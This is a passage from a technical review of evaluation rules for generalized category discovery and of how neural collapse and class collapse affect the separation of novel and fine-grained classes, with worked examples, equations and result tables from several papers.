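The *cycle margin* is the number of correct images a scorer loses by reassigning labels among outputs. For each output whose label changes, the number of images correct under the new label is subtracted from the number correct under the original label, and these differences are added. In the example, the margin is (7 − 46) + (5 − 44) = −78, so the swap raises the score by 78 images.

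More generally, start from the best assignment that leaves every known output with its own class. Let $C_{y \to i}$ be the number of images of class $y$ in output $i$, and let output $i$ originally stand for class $i$. A cycle gives output 1 to class 2, output 2 to class 3 and so on, until output $k$ goes to class 1. Its margin is

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( C_{i \to i} - C_{i+1 \to i} \right)$$

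where class $k+1$ means class 1. Wang and colleagues prove that global matching beats the starting assignment if and only if some cycle containing a known class has a negative margin. Any rearrangement breaks down into separate cycles whose effects add up. A cycle of novel classes alone can't help, because the starting assignment already pairs the novel outputs with the novel classes in the best way.

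Cycles can be longer than a swap, as in this invented case with two known classes:

| | Stags (known) | Polar bears (known) | Reindeer (novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag output | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Polar bear output | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Novel output | 0 | 25 | 20 |

With the original labels, 60 images are correct, and swapping any two labels lowers that total. But assigning the stag output to reindeer, the polar bear output to stags and the novel output to polar bears makes 30 + 25 + 25 = 80 images correct, so the margin is 60 − 80 = −20. This reassignment moves the polar bear output from one known class to another, and the stag output from a known class to the novel one.

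The proof also shows that global matching cannot improve a network's score if the network gets at least half of every class right under the original labels. After a cycle moves the labels, each class in it can be credited only with images that previously counted as errors, so the cycle can raise the score only if more than half the images in its classes were errors.

### Keeping the meaning of the known outputs

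Wang and colleagues propose *semantics-preserving evaluation*, which treats the two kinds of output differently. An image in a known output is correct only if it belongs to that output's class. Hungarian matching pairs only the novel outputs with the novel classes, using the novel images that landed in novel outputs. A novel image in a known output is always an error, and so is a known image in a novel output. The three rules compare as follows:

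| Rule | Can one output stand for two classes? | Can a known output change its class? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matching | Yes | Yes |
| Global matching | No | Yes |
| Semantics-preserving evaluation | No | No |

Overall accuracy is never lower under global matching than under the semantics-preserving rule, because global matching selects from all the assignments that rule allows, plus others. Accuracy on the novel classes alone can be higher or lower.

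### Seven systems scored under both rules

To see how often the difference matters, Wang and colleagues scored seven systems under both rules. Each combined a discovery method with an encoder pretrained by DINO or CLIP. The simplest method, SimGCD, trains one classifier for all the classes, using labels for the known outputs and the network's own predictions for the rest. LegoGCD and SimGCD-BIA build on it, while GET and its extension GET-TAR also use what CLIP learned from captions. The remaining method, *ProtoGCD* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), gives every class, known or novel, one learned vector in a shared space, partly to balance accuracy between the two groups.

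The two rules gave identical scores for all seven systems on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-100 only SimGCD with CLIP changed, losing 2.07 points of novel accuracy. On Herbarium 19 every system changed a lot. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranks in brackets:

| System | Novel, global | Novel, meanings kept | Known, global | Known, meanings kept |
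|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET, CLIP | 41.11 (1) | 17.10 (4) | 63.75 | 78.52 |
| SimGCD, CLIP | 38.26 (2) | 12.63 (7) | 64.39 | 77.34 |
| GET-TAR, CLIP | 37.77 (3) | 16.46 (5) | 65.08 | 78.59 |
| LegoGCD, DINO | 37.48 (4) | 17.98 (2) | 58.47 | 69.02 |
| SimGCD, DINO | 36.72 (5) | 17.66 (3) | 57.47 | 67.09 |
| ProtoGCD, DINO | 35.92 (6) | 18.52 (1) | 58.28 | 68.04 |
| SimGCD-BIA, DINO | 35.65 (7) | 16.34 (6) | 55.30 | 65.47 |

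Global matching raised all seven systems' scores for discovering novel species and lowered their scores for recognising known ones. For SimGCD with CLIP, it counted about 4,200 more novel images and about 1,150 fewer known images as correct, a net gain of 3,076 out of 25,356. It did so by reassigning 123 of the 341 known-species outputs, 119 to novel species and 4 to other known species.

The way researchers build these test sets probably adds to the problem. Half the images of each known species go into the labelled set, which leaves an average of about 26 unlabelled images per known species and 48 per novel one. When an output mixes the two, the novel species will often have more images in it, so global matching can raise the score by relabelling the output as the novel species. An odd result from 2022 may have the same cause. Vaze and colleagues adapted an older method, RankStats, and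 it scored only 19.2% on the five known classes of CIFAR-10, even though it had labels for them, but 60.5% on the five novel ones.

Much of the change in ranking rests on small differences. ProtoGCD moved from sixth to first in novel accuracy, but the top six systems under the new rule are within 2.2 points of one another, so another training run could easily reorder them. The fall of SimGCD with CLIP from second to last is more convincing. On the collections of birds, cars and aircraft, only systems below the top three changed places. The drops in novel accuracy there were below 5 points, except for GET-TAR on cars, which fell from 72.80% to 60.51%.

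In one case, SimGCD with DINO scored lower on novel bird species under global matching (58.09%) than under the semantics-preserving rule (58.39%). Global matching counted slightly fewer novel images as correct in exchange for more known ones, which raised known accuracy from 65.04% to 66.64%.

Wang and colleagues say the effect mainly concerns fine-grained classes, but it also appears on the full ImageNet. With 500 known and 500 novel classes, global matching raised novel accuracy by 5.19 to 7.36 points for the three systems they tested. The full set contains many more similar-looking classes than ImageNet-100, which may explain why the smaller set showed no gap.

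Global matching can also understate progress. Wang and colleagues added two training losses to SimGCD with CLIP. One adjusts the share of images that the network assigns to known classes, and the other pushes the vectors of the novel classes apart. On Herbarium 19, novel accuracy rose by 6.70 points under global matching and by 30.93 under their own matching rule. The larger gain is partly expected, because the first loss targets the errors that their rule exposes. It also required knowing what fraction of the images from known classes had labels. With an estimate of that fraction, the gain under their rule was 20.09 points.

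Features may separate novel classes well even when the score under the semantics-preserving rule is low, because the classifier can still send those classes to known outputs. Wang and colleagues plotted ten novel species from Herbarium 19 and found that several formed compact clusters in the features of GET, whose novel accuracy was only 17.10%. They recommend reporting both scores.

### Clusters without fixed meanings

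Global matching is still the right rule when all the outputs are interchangeable, as with ordinary k-means on unlabelled images, because no cluster is assigned to a particular class before the matching.

Many clustering systems for this task do use labels, though, so some clusters can be matched to known classes using the labelled images. Wang and colleagues run Hungarian matching on the labelled images alone to find one cluster for each known class. They fix those pairings before looking at the unlabelled images, and treat the remaining clusters as novel. They tested this on SelEx, a clustering method, combined with the same feature adjustment as SimGCD-BIA. Accuracy on novel classes dropped by 2.75 points on CIFAR-100, 2.15 on cars, 1.93 on Herbarium 19 and less than 1 on birds and aircraft. On average, these drops were smaller than those of the classifiers.

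The approach works only as well as the clusters fit the labels. On birds, 99.93% of the labelled images were in the cluster chosen for their class. On Herbarium 19 the share was 82.93%, so it was less certain which classes some of the "known" clusters represented.

The semantics-preserving rule also has to handle a wrong estimate of the number of classes. If there are too many novel outputs, it counts images in the leftover ones as errors, just as ordinary ACC does with leftover clusters. If there are too few, some novel classes go unmatched. In both cases, the known outputs stay assigned to their known classes. For SimGCD with CLIP on cars, where the estimate was 136 novel classes instead of 98, global matching still gave a novel score 3.91 points higher than the semantics-preserving rule.

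Clusters of text can also be matched to classes by meaning. *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a test of text categorisation in 12 languages, takes characteristic keywords from each discovered class and measures how similar they are in meaning to the names of the true classes. Hungarian matching then maximises total similarity instead of the number of correctly classified texts. This avoids assigning labels simply because they raise accuracy, but the result depends on how well a language model compares the words.

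### Images that arrive one at a time

In *on-the-fly category discovery*, a system first learns the known classes from labelled images. It then receives unlabelled images one by one and must immediately assign each to a known class, an existing novel cluster or a new cluster. *PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores such systems under two rules. *Greedy-Hungarian* matches clusters to classes separately for known and novel images, while *Strict-Hungarian* uses one global matching for all images. *TALON* (2026) also reports both.

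The two rules can give very different scores. On CIFAR-10, an earlier system called SMILE had 99.3% accuracy on known classes under the greedy rule and 39.9% under the strict one. Its novel accuracy fell less, from 67.6% to 54.9%. A likely reason is that some clusters contained both a known and a novel class. The greedy rule counts such a cluster for both classes, while the strict rule assigns it to only one, probably the novel class, since each novel class in this test has about twice as many images as each known one. Of the six systems that Tang and colleagues scored under both rules, SMILE ranked first in known accuracy under the greedy rule but fourth under the strict one.

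Both rules first keep only the largest clusters, up to the number of true classes, and count images in all other clusters as errors. This penalises systems that create far too many clusters. One version of SMILE produced 2,953 clusters for 196 car models, so the images in 2,757 of those clusters counted as errors.

Discarding small clusters can understate accuracy on rare classes. Suppose a system splits a class of 1,000 images into two clusters of 500 and puts all ten images of a rare class in a third. Because there are two true classes, the rules keep only the two large clusters, and accuracy on the rare class is 0%. Hungarian matching on all three clusters would give 100% accuracy on that class.

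Strict-Hungarian can still match a known class's output to a different class. Tang and colleagues' system keeps a fixed reference vector for each known class, so a scorer could keep each known output assigned to its own class, but their main comparison uses only the greedy and strict rules.

When unlabelled images arrive in batches and the network keeps learning, researchers also want to know whether it forgets the known classes. *Proxy Anchor-based Unsupervised Learning for Continuous Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) measures forgetting as the largest drop in accuracy on the known classes between the start and any later step. This measure could miss some forgetting if the scorer matches outputs to classes again at each step. For example, a network that gradually began putting stags in a novel output and reindeer in the stag output might show no drop.

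Papers in this setting define the measure of discovery differently. The 2023 paper averages novel accuracy over all the steps, while He and colleagues use the same symbol for novel accuracy at the final step. A system whose novel accuracy went from 60% to 50% to 40% would score 50% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

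## When each known class shrinks to a point

When a network trains for long enough on a fixed set of classes, the feature vectors of each class tend to bunch together until they nearly coincide. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it *neural collapse*. It is a plausible reason why novel classes are hard to separate, since an encoder that has erased the differences among stags may also have erased those between reindeer and grizzlies. Some experiments support this explanation, but in others collapse seems to help with novel classes.

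### Four properties

Full neural collapse has four properties:

1. The feature vectors of each known class shrink to their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all the means, have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible.
3. The weight vector $w_c$ of each class points in the same direction as the mean of that class.
4. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class mean.

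The class means then form a *simplex*, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Its angles follow from a short calculation. Suppose $K$ vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine $c$ with one another. The squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$, which cannot be negative, so

$$c \geq -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

In a simplex the vectors sum to zero, and the cosine between each pair is as low as it can be for all pairs at once. This cosine is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three and about −0.01 for 100, so with many classes the means are almost at right angles.

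Researchers usually track the shrinking of the classes with a ratio of variability within classes to variability between them. Harun and colleagues use the form

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K} \operatorname{trace}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ describes how the vectors scatter around their own class means, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the class means do not differ. With 100 classes, the means differ along at most 99 directions. The ratio is roughly the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, averaged over those directions. A value of 0 means complete collapse. The class-distance normalised variance $V$ is similar, but it compares two classes at a time and counts spread in every direction.

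### Three known classes in a plane

Suppose a network with 512 numbers in its feature vector learns to classify stags, polar bears and owls. After full collapse, and with suitable axes, the class means could lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with zeros in the other 510 coordinates. The means form a triangle in a plane, and the training images have only three distinct feature vectors.

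Before collapse is complete, the ratio depends on the spread within the plane. The class means have a variance of 0.5 along each of the plane's two axes. If every class has a variance of $v$ along each axis, the ratio is $4v/3$, which gives 0.33 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.013 for a standard deviation of 0.1. Spread in the other 510 directions does not affect the ratio, so a network could have a ratio near zero and still represent differences within a class, such as antler size or fur colour, in those directions.

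Even full collapse on the training images does not determine where novel images land. Encoders that map every stag, polar bear and owl in the training set to the same three points can still map other images differently. One might put reindeer on the stag corner and grizzlies on the polar bear corner, which separates the novel classes from each other but not from the known ones. Another might put both at the centre of the triangle, where a detector could reject them but could not tell them apart. A third might put reindeer one unit above a point in the plane and grizzlies one unit below it. The weight vectors lie in the plane, so the two animals would have identical logits, but their feature vectors would be 2 units apart.

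Novel classes can also form separate clusters within the plane, but they quickly become crowded as their number grows. Ten classes spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are only 0.62 from their neighbours, whereas every pair in a ten-class simplex, which needs nine dimensions, is 1.49 apart.

### The case against collapse

The argument that collapse harms novel classes has two premises and a conclusion:

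1. Training on known classes removes variation that does not help to predict their labels.
2. Novel classes differ from one another in that variation.
3. Novel classes therefore become hard to separate.

How far the removal goes depends on the training. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 800 rounds, without randomly altering the images. The feature vectors of two images from the same class then had an average cosine of 0.98, which is close to full collapse. Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17 network for 100 rounds on 100 ImageNet classes, with random cropping and flipping. In the directions that separated the class means, the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them was still 0.766, so these classes were far from single points.

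Whether novel classes differ in the removed variation depends on which classes are known. A network that must distinguish 1,000 classes has to keep many more differences than one that must distinguish three, and some of them will probably be useful for other classes. Galanti and colleagues used two divisions of the CIFAR-100 classes, each with about 60 classes for training and 20 for testing. One division was random, and the other kept broad groups of classes together, so that the test classes came from groups absent from training. With five labelled images for each of five novel classes, accuracy was 81.5% under the random division and 57.2% under the grouped one. The drop fits the second premise, but it may also have occurred because the test classes in the grouped division came from just four groups and so probably resembled one another more.

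The conclusion does not strictly follow, because an encoder can map all stags to nearly the same point and still map different novel animals to different points. A linear probe may also be able to use a difference that has shrunk but not vanished, even if k-means misses it. The argument is therefore stronger for category discovery without labels than for classification with them, and in both cases only measurements on novel images can show whether it holds.

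### Better detection, worse transfer

Harun and colleagues measured the collapse ratio at many layers of VGG17, along with two error rates on images from outside the 100 training classes. The *detection error* was the FPR95, the share of outside images that pass as known at the usual threshold. The *transfer error* was the error of a new classifier trained with labels to tell the outside classes apart. Across layers and four outside datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. Since a low ratio means strong collapse, the more collapsed layers tended to be better at detecting outside images and worse at telling outside classes apart.

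These correlations do not show how large the effect is, because the researchers first rescaled the errors for each dataset to run from 0 at the best layer to 1 at the worst. The correlations are also weak evidence that collapse is the cause, because later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways too.

Shrinking the known classes could plausibly make novel ones easier to detect, though, if the novel vectors don't shrink too. Suppose that, along one direction, the known vectors have a bell-shaped spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the novel vectors are spread evenly between −5 and 5. A detector that accepts the central 95% of the known vectors accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, which includes 39% of the novel ones. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the novel vectors stay where they are, the detector accepts only 3.9% of them. If the range of the novel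 vectors shrinks by the same factor, it still accepts 39%.

Compressing the known classes therefore helps detection only if novel inputs do not land on the points those classes shrink to. It harms transfer if the novel classes become indistinguishable from one another. If reindeer and grizzlies both land at the centre of the triangle, they can be detected as novel because they are far from every known class, but they cannot be told apart because they are on top of each other.

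### Splitting the two jobs between layers

Harun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by preventing collapse in the encoder and encouraging it in the projector, the extra block of layers before the classifier. They trained the encoder with an additional loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i \rVert$$

Here $\bar{z}_n$ is the encoder's vector for image $n$ in a batch of $N$ images, scaled to length 1. The loss depends on the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour. If a class shrinks to a point, these distances approach zero and the loss grows without limit. Harun and colleagues multiplied this loss by 0.05 and added it to the classification loss. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over the batch, with group normalisation, which treats each image separately.

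The projector has two layers whose weights form simplexes and are fixed before training. Its output is scaled to length 1, which strengthens collapse.

The table compares the two places with ordinary networks that had neither the extra loss nor the fixed projector. The errors are averages over eight outside datasets:

| Network | Features from | Collapse ratio | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
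|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.766 | 49.54 | 94.92 |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.110 | 49.42 | 97.40 |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.467 | 52.68 | 90.17 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
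| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 63.53 | 83.16 |

In all three designs, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder, detected outside images better and transferred worse. Some of the outside datasets may contain known classes, such as one made up of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. But the pattern also held for VGG17 on NINCO, a collection whose creators removed anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. Transfer error rose from 24.32% at the encoder to 64.97% at the projector, while detection error fell from 84.95% to 67.69%. Collapse barely helped detect photographs of aircraft, where the error was about 99% at both the encoder and the projector.

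The collapse ratio is a much poorer guide to detection when comparing different networks. The ordinary VGG17's ratio fell between those of the modified network's encoder and projector, but its detection error was higher than both of theirs. The ViT-Tiny projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary ViT-Tiny but detected outside images better. When Harun and colleagues gave VGG17 a projector with one layer instead of two, the ratio fell slightly, from 0.393 to 0.375, but the detection error rose from 65.10% to 87.37%. The classifier weights in the one-layer version were further from a simplex, so the arrangement of the classes may matter as well as their tightness.

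Other changes also had large effects on transfer. Training with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy barely changed the encoder's ratio, at 2.267, but raised the transfer error from 41.85% to 59.56%. With batch normalisation, the modified VGG17 had a transfer error of 51.96%, worse than the ordinary network's 49.54%. Its encoder was more collapsed, with a ratio of 1.401, which fits the argument against collapse. But Harun and colleagues also argue against batch normalisation because outside images have different statistics from the training images.

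The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that the collapse ratio itself explains why detection and transfer work best at different places in a network.

### When collapse extends to new classes

Galanti and colleagues view collapse more favourably because they expect novel classes to form tight clusters, as known classes do.

The proof treats whole classes as data points. A pollster who questions a random sample of people can estimate the views of people outside the sample, and the estimate improves with the size of the sample. In the same way, if an encoder forms tight clusters for $l$ randomly chosen classes, it should do so for other classes from the same source. Leaving out a factor that grows very slowly with $l$, the result has the form

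$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{novel}}] \leq \overline{V}_{\text{known}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{l}}$$

where $\overline{V}_{\text{known}}$ is the average class-distance normalised variance between known classes, and $C$ depends on the encoders that training could produce. Going from 5 known classes to 60 reduces $1/\sqrt{l}$ from 0.45 to 0.13.

The result requires known and novel classes to be drawn at random from the same source. It also requires every encoder that training could produce to keep the means of any two classes, including novel ones, at least a fixed distance apart. $C$ grows rapidly as that distance shrinks.

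The condition on distances assumes much of what is in dispute. An encoder that maps reindeer and grizzlies to the same point violates it, and that is the failure that concerns critics of collapse. In their follow-up paper, Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to justify. With infinitely many possible classes and feature vectors of limited length, some class means must be arbitrarily close together, and the expected variance can then be infinite even if the encoder makes very few errors.

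The follow-up's direct bound on the few-label error avoids this problem because it requires a minimum distance only between the means of the known classes, which researchers can measure. But with the constants in the proof, one term of the bound alone exceeds 100% error unless the network has trained on more than 50 million classes. The theory gives a reason to expect that more known classes will help, but it doesn't show how many are enough.

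In experiments, Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 5 to 60 randomly selected classes from four image collections, then measured $V$ on classes left out of training. They also tested how well a simple linear classifier could distinguish five novel classes, given one or five labelled images of each. On Mini-ImageNet, a small selection of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 58.1% with one labelled image per class and 72.0% with five, compared with 20% for guessing.

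As training continued, the clusters of the known classes became tighter, both for training images and for new images of the same classes. Training on more known classes made the known clusters looser, because the task was harder, but it made the novel clusters tighter and the novel classes easier to learn. The networks trained on the fewest classes therefore had the tightest known clusters but did worst on novel classes. Novel clusters remained considerably looser than known ones, except on a dataset of handwritten characters.

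One result from these experiments suggests that long training can reduce accuracy on novel classes. To avoid overfitting to the known classes, Galanti and colleagues tried using a network from the first 60 rounds of training, chosen by its accuracy on new images of the known classes, instead of networks from rounds 90 to 100. Accuracy with five labels per novel class rose from 72.4% to 74.7% on Mini-ImageNet and from 54.1% to 56.9% on the grouped division of CIFAR-100. They did not report how collapsed the networks were at the two stages, so collapse is only one possible explanation.

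The results of Galanti and colleagues conflict less with those of Harun and colleagues than they first appear to. Harun and colleagues took most of their outside images from quite different collections, such as flowers and aircraft, so the known and novel classes were not drawn from one source. They also trained their transfer classifiers on many labelled images. With many labels, a classifier can use small differences that survive in the features, so any lost information hurts its accuracy. With one to five labels, tight clusters help a lot, because a single image is then a good estimate of its class mean. The number of known classes does not explain the disagreement, since Harun and colleagues used 100.

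Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels that would reward shrinking a class to a point. Luthra and colleagues measured directional collapse in such encoders, but much of the total spread remained, and some of it might distinguish further classes. However, they apparently did not test classes missing from training.

### Giving novel classes their own corners

If a simplex is a good arrangement for known classes, one could also impose it on novel ones. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by fixing one target vector for each class, known or novel, before training begins. The targets form a simplex, so each class has its own corner.

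The labelled images show which classes are known, but the system must work out which images belong to each novel corner. It starts from an encoder pretrained with DINO and trains only the last layer and a small added network. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Cluster the feature vectors of the images, with as many clusters as there are classes.
2. Match the new clusters to those from the previous round, so that each cluster keeps the same target.
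3. In each cluster, select the images closest to the centre and pull their vectors towards the cluster's target.
4. Pull the labelled images towards the targets matched to their classes.

Pulling works by penalising the squared distance between a vector and its target. The system also uses contrastive losses throughout. To see which part mattered, Han and colleagues switched each kind of pulling on and off. These are the average accuracies over six image collections:

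| Images pulled towards targets | Known classes (%) | Novel classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| Labelled images only | 75.2 | 58.3 |
| Clustered images only | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Both | 74.9 | 64.9 |

Imposing the geometry on labelled images alone raised accuracy on novel classes by less than a percentage point on average, and lowered it from 80.8% to 79.3% on ImageNet-100. Nearly all the overall improvement came from also pulling the clustered images toward targets, because these included unlabelled images of the novel classes.

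The matching between rounds also helped, raising novel accuracy on bird species from 70.0% to 77.8% when only the clustered images were pulled. Without it, the target for a cluster of reindeer might change from one round to the next, so training would keep moving the same images back and forth.

This approach can reinforce its own clustering mistakes. If a cluster mixes two species, the loss pulls both towards the same corner and removes the differences that might have separated them later. The number of corners must also match the number of classes. When the system had to estimate that number, its average accuracy on novel classes fell from 64.9% to 59.7%. A simplex also places every pair of classes equally far apart, so a fully collapsed encoder would place reindeer no closer to stags than to owls.

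An earlier method, TRAILER, also used a fixed classifier, with a cross-entropy loss on both labelled images and images with guessed labels. Its accuracy on novel bird classes was 61.9%, compared with 73.8% for the full system of Han and colleagues. The systems differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simplex.

### Reserved slots with no images

Han and colleagues could give novel classes their own targets because their system trained on unlabelled images of those classes. In open-set recognition such images are usually missing, but some systems still reserve extra outputs for unknown classes. Li and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper on imbalanced datasets that, as the loss approaches its minimum, the weight vectors of these empty classes become identical to one another and at right angles to those of the known classes, which still form a simplex.

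The reason is fairly simple. With softmax and cross-entropy, each training image $x$ changes the weight vector of an incorrect class $j$ in proportion to

$$-p(j \mid x)\, h$$

where $h$ is the feature vector of the image. This pushes the weight vector away from the image. A known class also has images of its own, which pull its weight vector towards them. An empty class has none, so its weight vector only moves away from the known images. All the empty classes face the same images, and the theorem fixes the length of every weight vector at 1, so they all end up pointing in the same direction, opposite to the average known feature vector. As the known classes approach a simplex, this average shrinks to zero. In the example with stags, polar bears and owls, all the empty weight vectors would then point straight up from the plane, or all straight down.

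The offsets of the empty classes also change, pushing their logits further and further below those of the known classes as the loss approaches its minimum. This happens because no training image belongs to an empty class, so giving those classes any probability only increases the loss. Reserving several slots therefore does not prepare a classifier to recognise several novel classes, because the slots behave as a single slot that the classifier would almost never use with enough training.

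Li and colleagues tested the theorem by removing all images of some classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while keeping the outputs for those classes. The average cosine between the weight vectors of the removed classes was at least 0.9997 in every test with a ViT-Tiny, and at least 0.999 with a ResNet18 when the loss treated each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. But with ordinary cross-entropy, the ResNet18 values ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 after 1,000 rounds of training. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, and a real network may finish training far from that minimum.

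This result concerns only the classifier and does not prove that novel classes themselves merge into one. The proof minimizes the loss over the feature vectors of the training images, which can take any value, and includes no encoder that could turn a new image into a vector. The experiments have the same limit, because Li and colleagues measured weight vectors and the features of known training images, but did not report features for images of the removed classes.

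Suppose the encoder puts reindeer one unit above the plane of the known classes and grizzlies one unit below. For any given animal, all the empty slots have the same logit, so the classifier cannot assign reindeer to one slot and grizzlies to another. A linear probe trained on one labelled image of each could still separate the two animals perfectly.

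## When differences inside a known class are lost

A network trained only with the labels "dog" and "cat" may later have to separate poodles from beagles. The labels didn't distinguish the breeds, so training may have erased the differences between them. *Class collapse* is this loss of differences between subclasses of a known class. It differs from neural collapse, in which the vectors of a class shrink almost to a point, because the small differences that remain after neural collapse can still correspond to the breeds.

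Researchers test for class collapse with *coarse-to-fine transfer*. They train an encoder on broad labels, freeze it and fit a linear probe with finer labels. Poodles and beagles that were both labeled "dog" can stand in for novel classes because training did not reward the encoder for separating them.

The analogy is imperfect, because the training images included both breeds under one label, which pushed the network to treat them alike. Training without horses would not have pushed the network to treat them like any other class. The breed test may therefore be harder than a test on truly novel classes, but it may also be easier, because the encoder could learn features from images of the breeds.

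### Five labels, ten classes

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found a clear case of neural collapse without class collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its vectors formed five tight clusters. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions, used k-means to split each cluster in two, and trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. Under the best matching of groups to original classes, the probe was over 93% accurate on new images, about as accurate as a network trained with all ten labels.

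But airplanes and dogs differ far more than two dog breeds do. When Yang and colleagues trained the network on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, it mixed crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles. Subclasses separated much better when they were grouped into superclasses at random. The fine structure on CIFAR-10 also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

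Measures of overall spread can miss class collapse. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a similar failure outside images, in a self-supervised network for graphs (sets of linked nodes). The network's vectors varied a lot between inputs and filled many dimensions, but they were constant within each category. Retrieval, which needed the differences within categories, scored zero in configurations where a probe for a different set of labels still scored between 0.60 and 0.96.

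### Why the supervised contrastive loss merges a class

Much of the theory concerns the *supervised contrastive loss*, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced in its current form. For image $i$, it is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{p \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(v_i \cdot v_a / \tau)}$$

Here $P_i$ contains the other images in the batch with the same label, and every vector has length 1. The numerator rewards similarity to images of the same class, while the denominator penalises similarity to every other image in the batch, including those of the same class.

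For a batch with equally many images of each class, a short argument shows why the minimum puts all dogs at one point:

1. The loss equals the logarithm of the denominator minus the average same-class similarity divided by $\tau$.
2. Exponentials grow ever faster, so for a given average similarity, the denominator is smallest when all same-class similarities are equal. A poodle that is closer to other poodles than to beagles therefore has a higher loss.
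3. If all same-class similarities equal $s$ and all other similarities equal $d$, the loss becomes $\log(|P_i| + |N_i|\, e^{-(s-d)/\tau})$, where $N_i$ contains the images of other classes. It falls as the gap $s - d$ widens.
4. The largest possible $s$ is 1, which requires all vectors of a class to coincide. Spreading a class out lowers $s$ and also raises the lowest value of $d$ that the classes can reach together, so it can only narrow the largest possible gap.

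Suppose a batch has two poodles, two beagles and two cats from each of two breeds, and $\tau = 0.5$. With every dog at (1, 0) and every cat at (−1, 0), the loss is 1.12 per image. Rotating one breed of each species 30 degrees clockwise and the other 30 degrees anticlockwise makes the breeds distinct, and a vertical line still separates dogs from cats perfectly, but the loss rises to 1.29.

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that, in general, the total supervised contrastive loss over all possible batches is at its minimum if and only if all the vectors in each class are at that class's own corner of a simplex. The proof assumes equally large classes, enough dimensions and an encoder that can produce any arrangement of vectors. Cross-entropy has a similar minimum if the vectors have limited length, but in experiments, networks trained with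 the supervised contrastive loss came closer to their minimum than networks trained with cross-entropy did.

The theorem covers only training images, and it applies to the vectors used to compute the loss. Khosla and colleagues computed the loss on the output of an extra projection network, which they discarded after training. The encoder's output can keep differences that the projection removes.

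### Pushing images of one class apart

One remedy is to add a loss that spreads each class out. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, gave a weight of $1-\alpha$ to a variant of the supervised contrastive loss and a weight of $\alpha$ to this class-conditional term:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_i' / \tau)}{\sum_{p \in P_i} \exp(v_i \cdot v_p / \tau)}$$

The vector $v_i'$ belongs to an altered copy of image $i$. The term pulls the image and its copy together and pushes the image away from others in its class. Chen and colleagues proved for two classes that, over a range of $\alpha$, placing each class at two separate points gives a lower loss than either complete collapse or an even spread over the whole sphere.

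Spread alone does not group the breeds, however. If the encoder swapped the vectors of a poodle and a beagle, along with those of their altered copies, the loss would stay the same. Two neat breed clusters and a random mixture of dogs can therefore have the same loss. In practice the altered copies help, probably because networks tend to give similar inputs similar vectors. Without the alterations, subclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.1% to 41.7%.

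Chen and colleagues also trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and attached its vector to the encoder's. Theirs learned to predict the broad label as well. The table gives probe accuracy on subclasses, in per cent, after training on broad labels. All the contrastive encoders also had a cross-entropy loss on the broad labels:

| Dataset (broad / fine classes) | Supervised contrastive | With class-conditional term | With term and autoencoder | Ordinary contrastive |
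|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2 / 10) | 51.8 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 / 100) | 56.1 | 58.7 | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-100, unequal subclasses (20 / 100) | 49.8 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 56.4 |
| Handwritten digits (2 / 10) | 95.4 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.4 |
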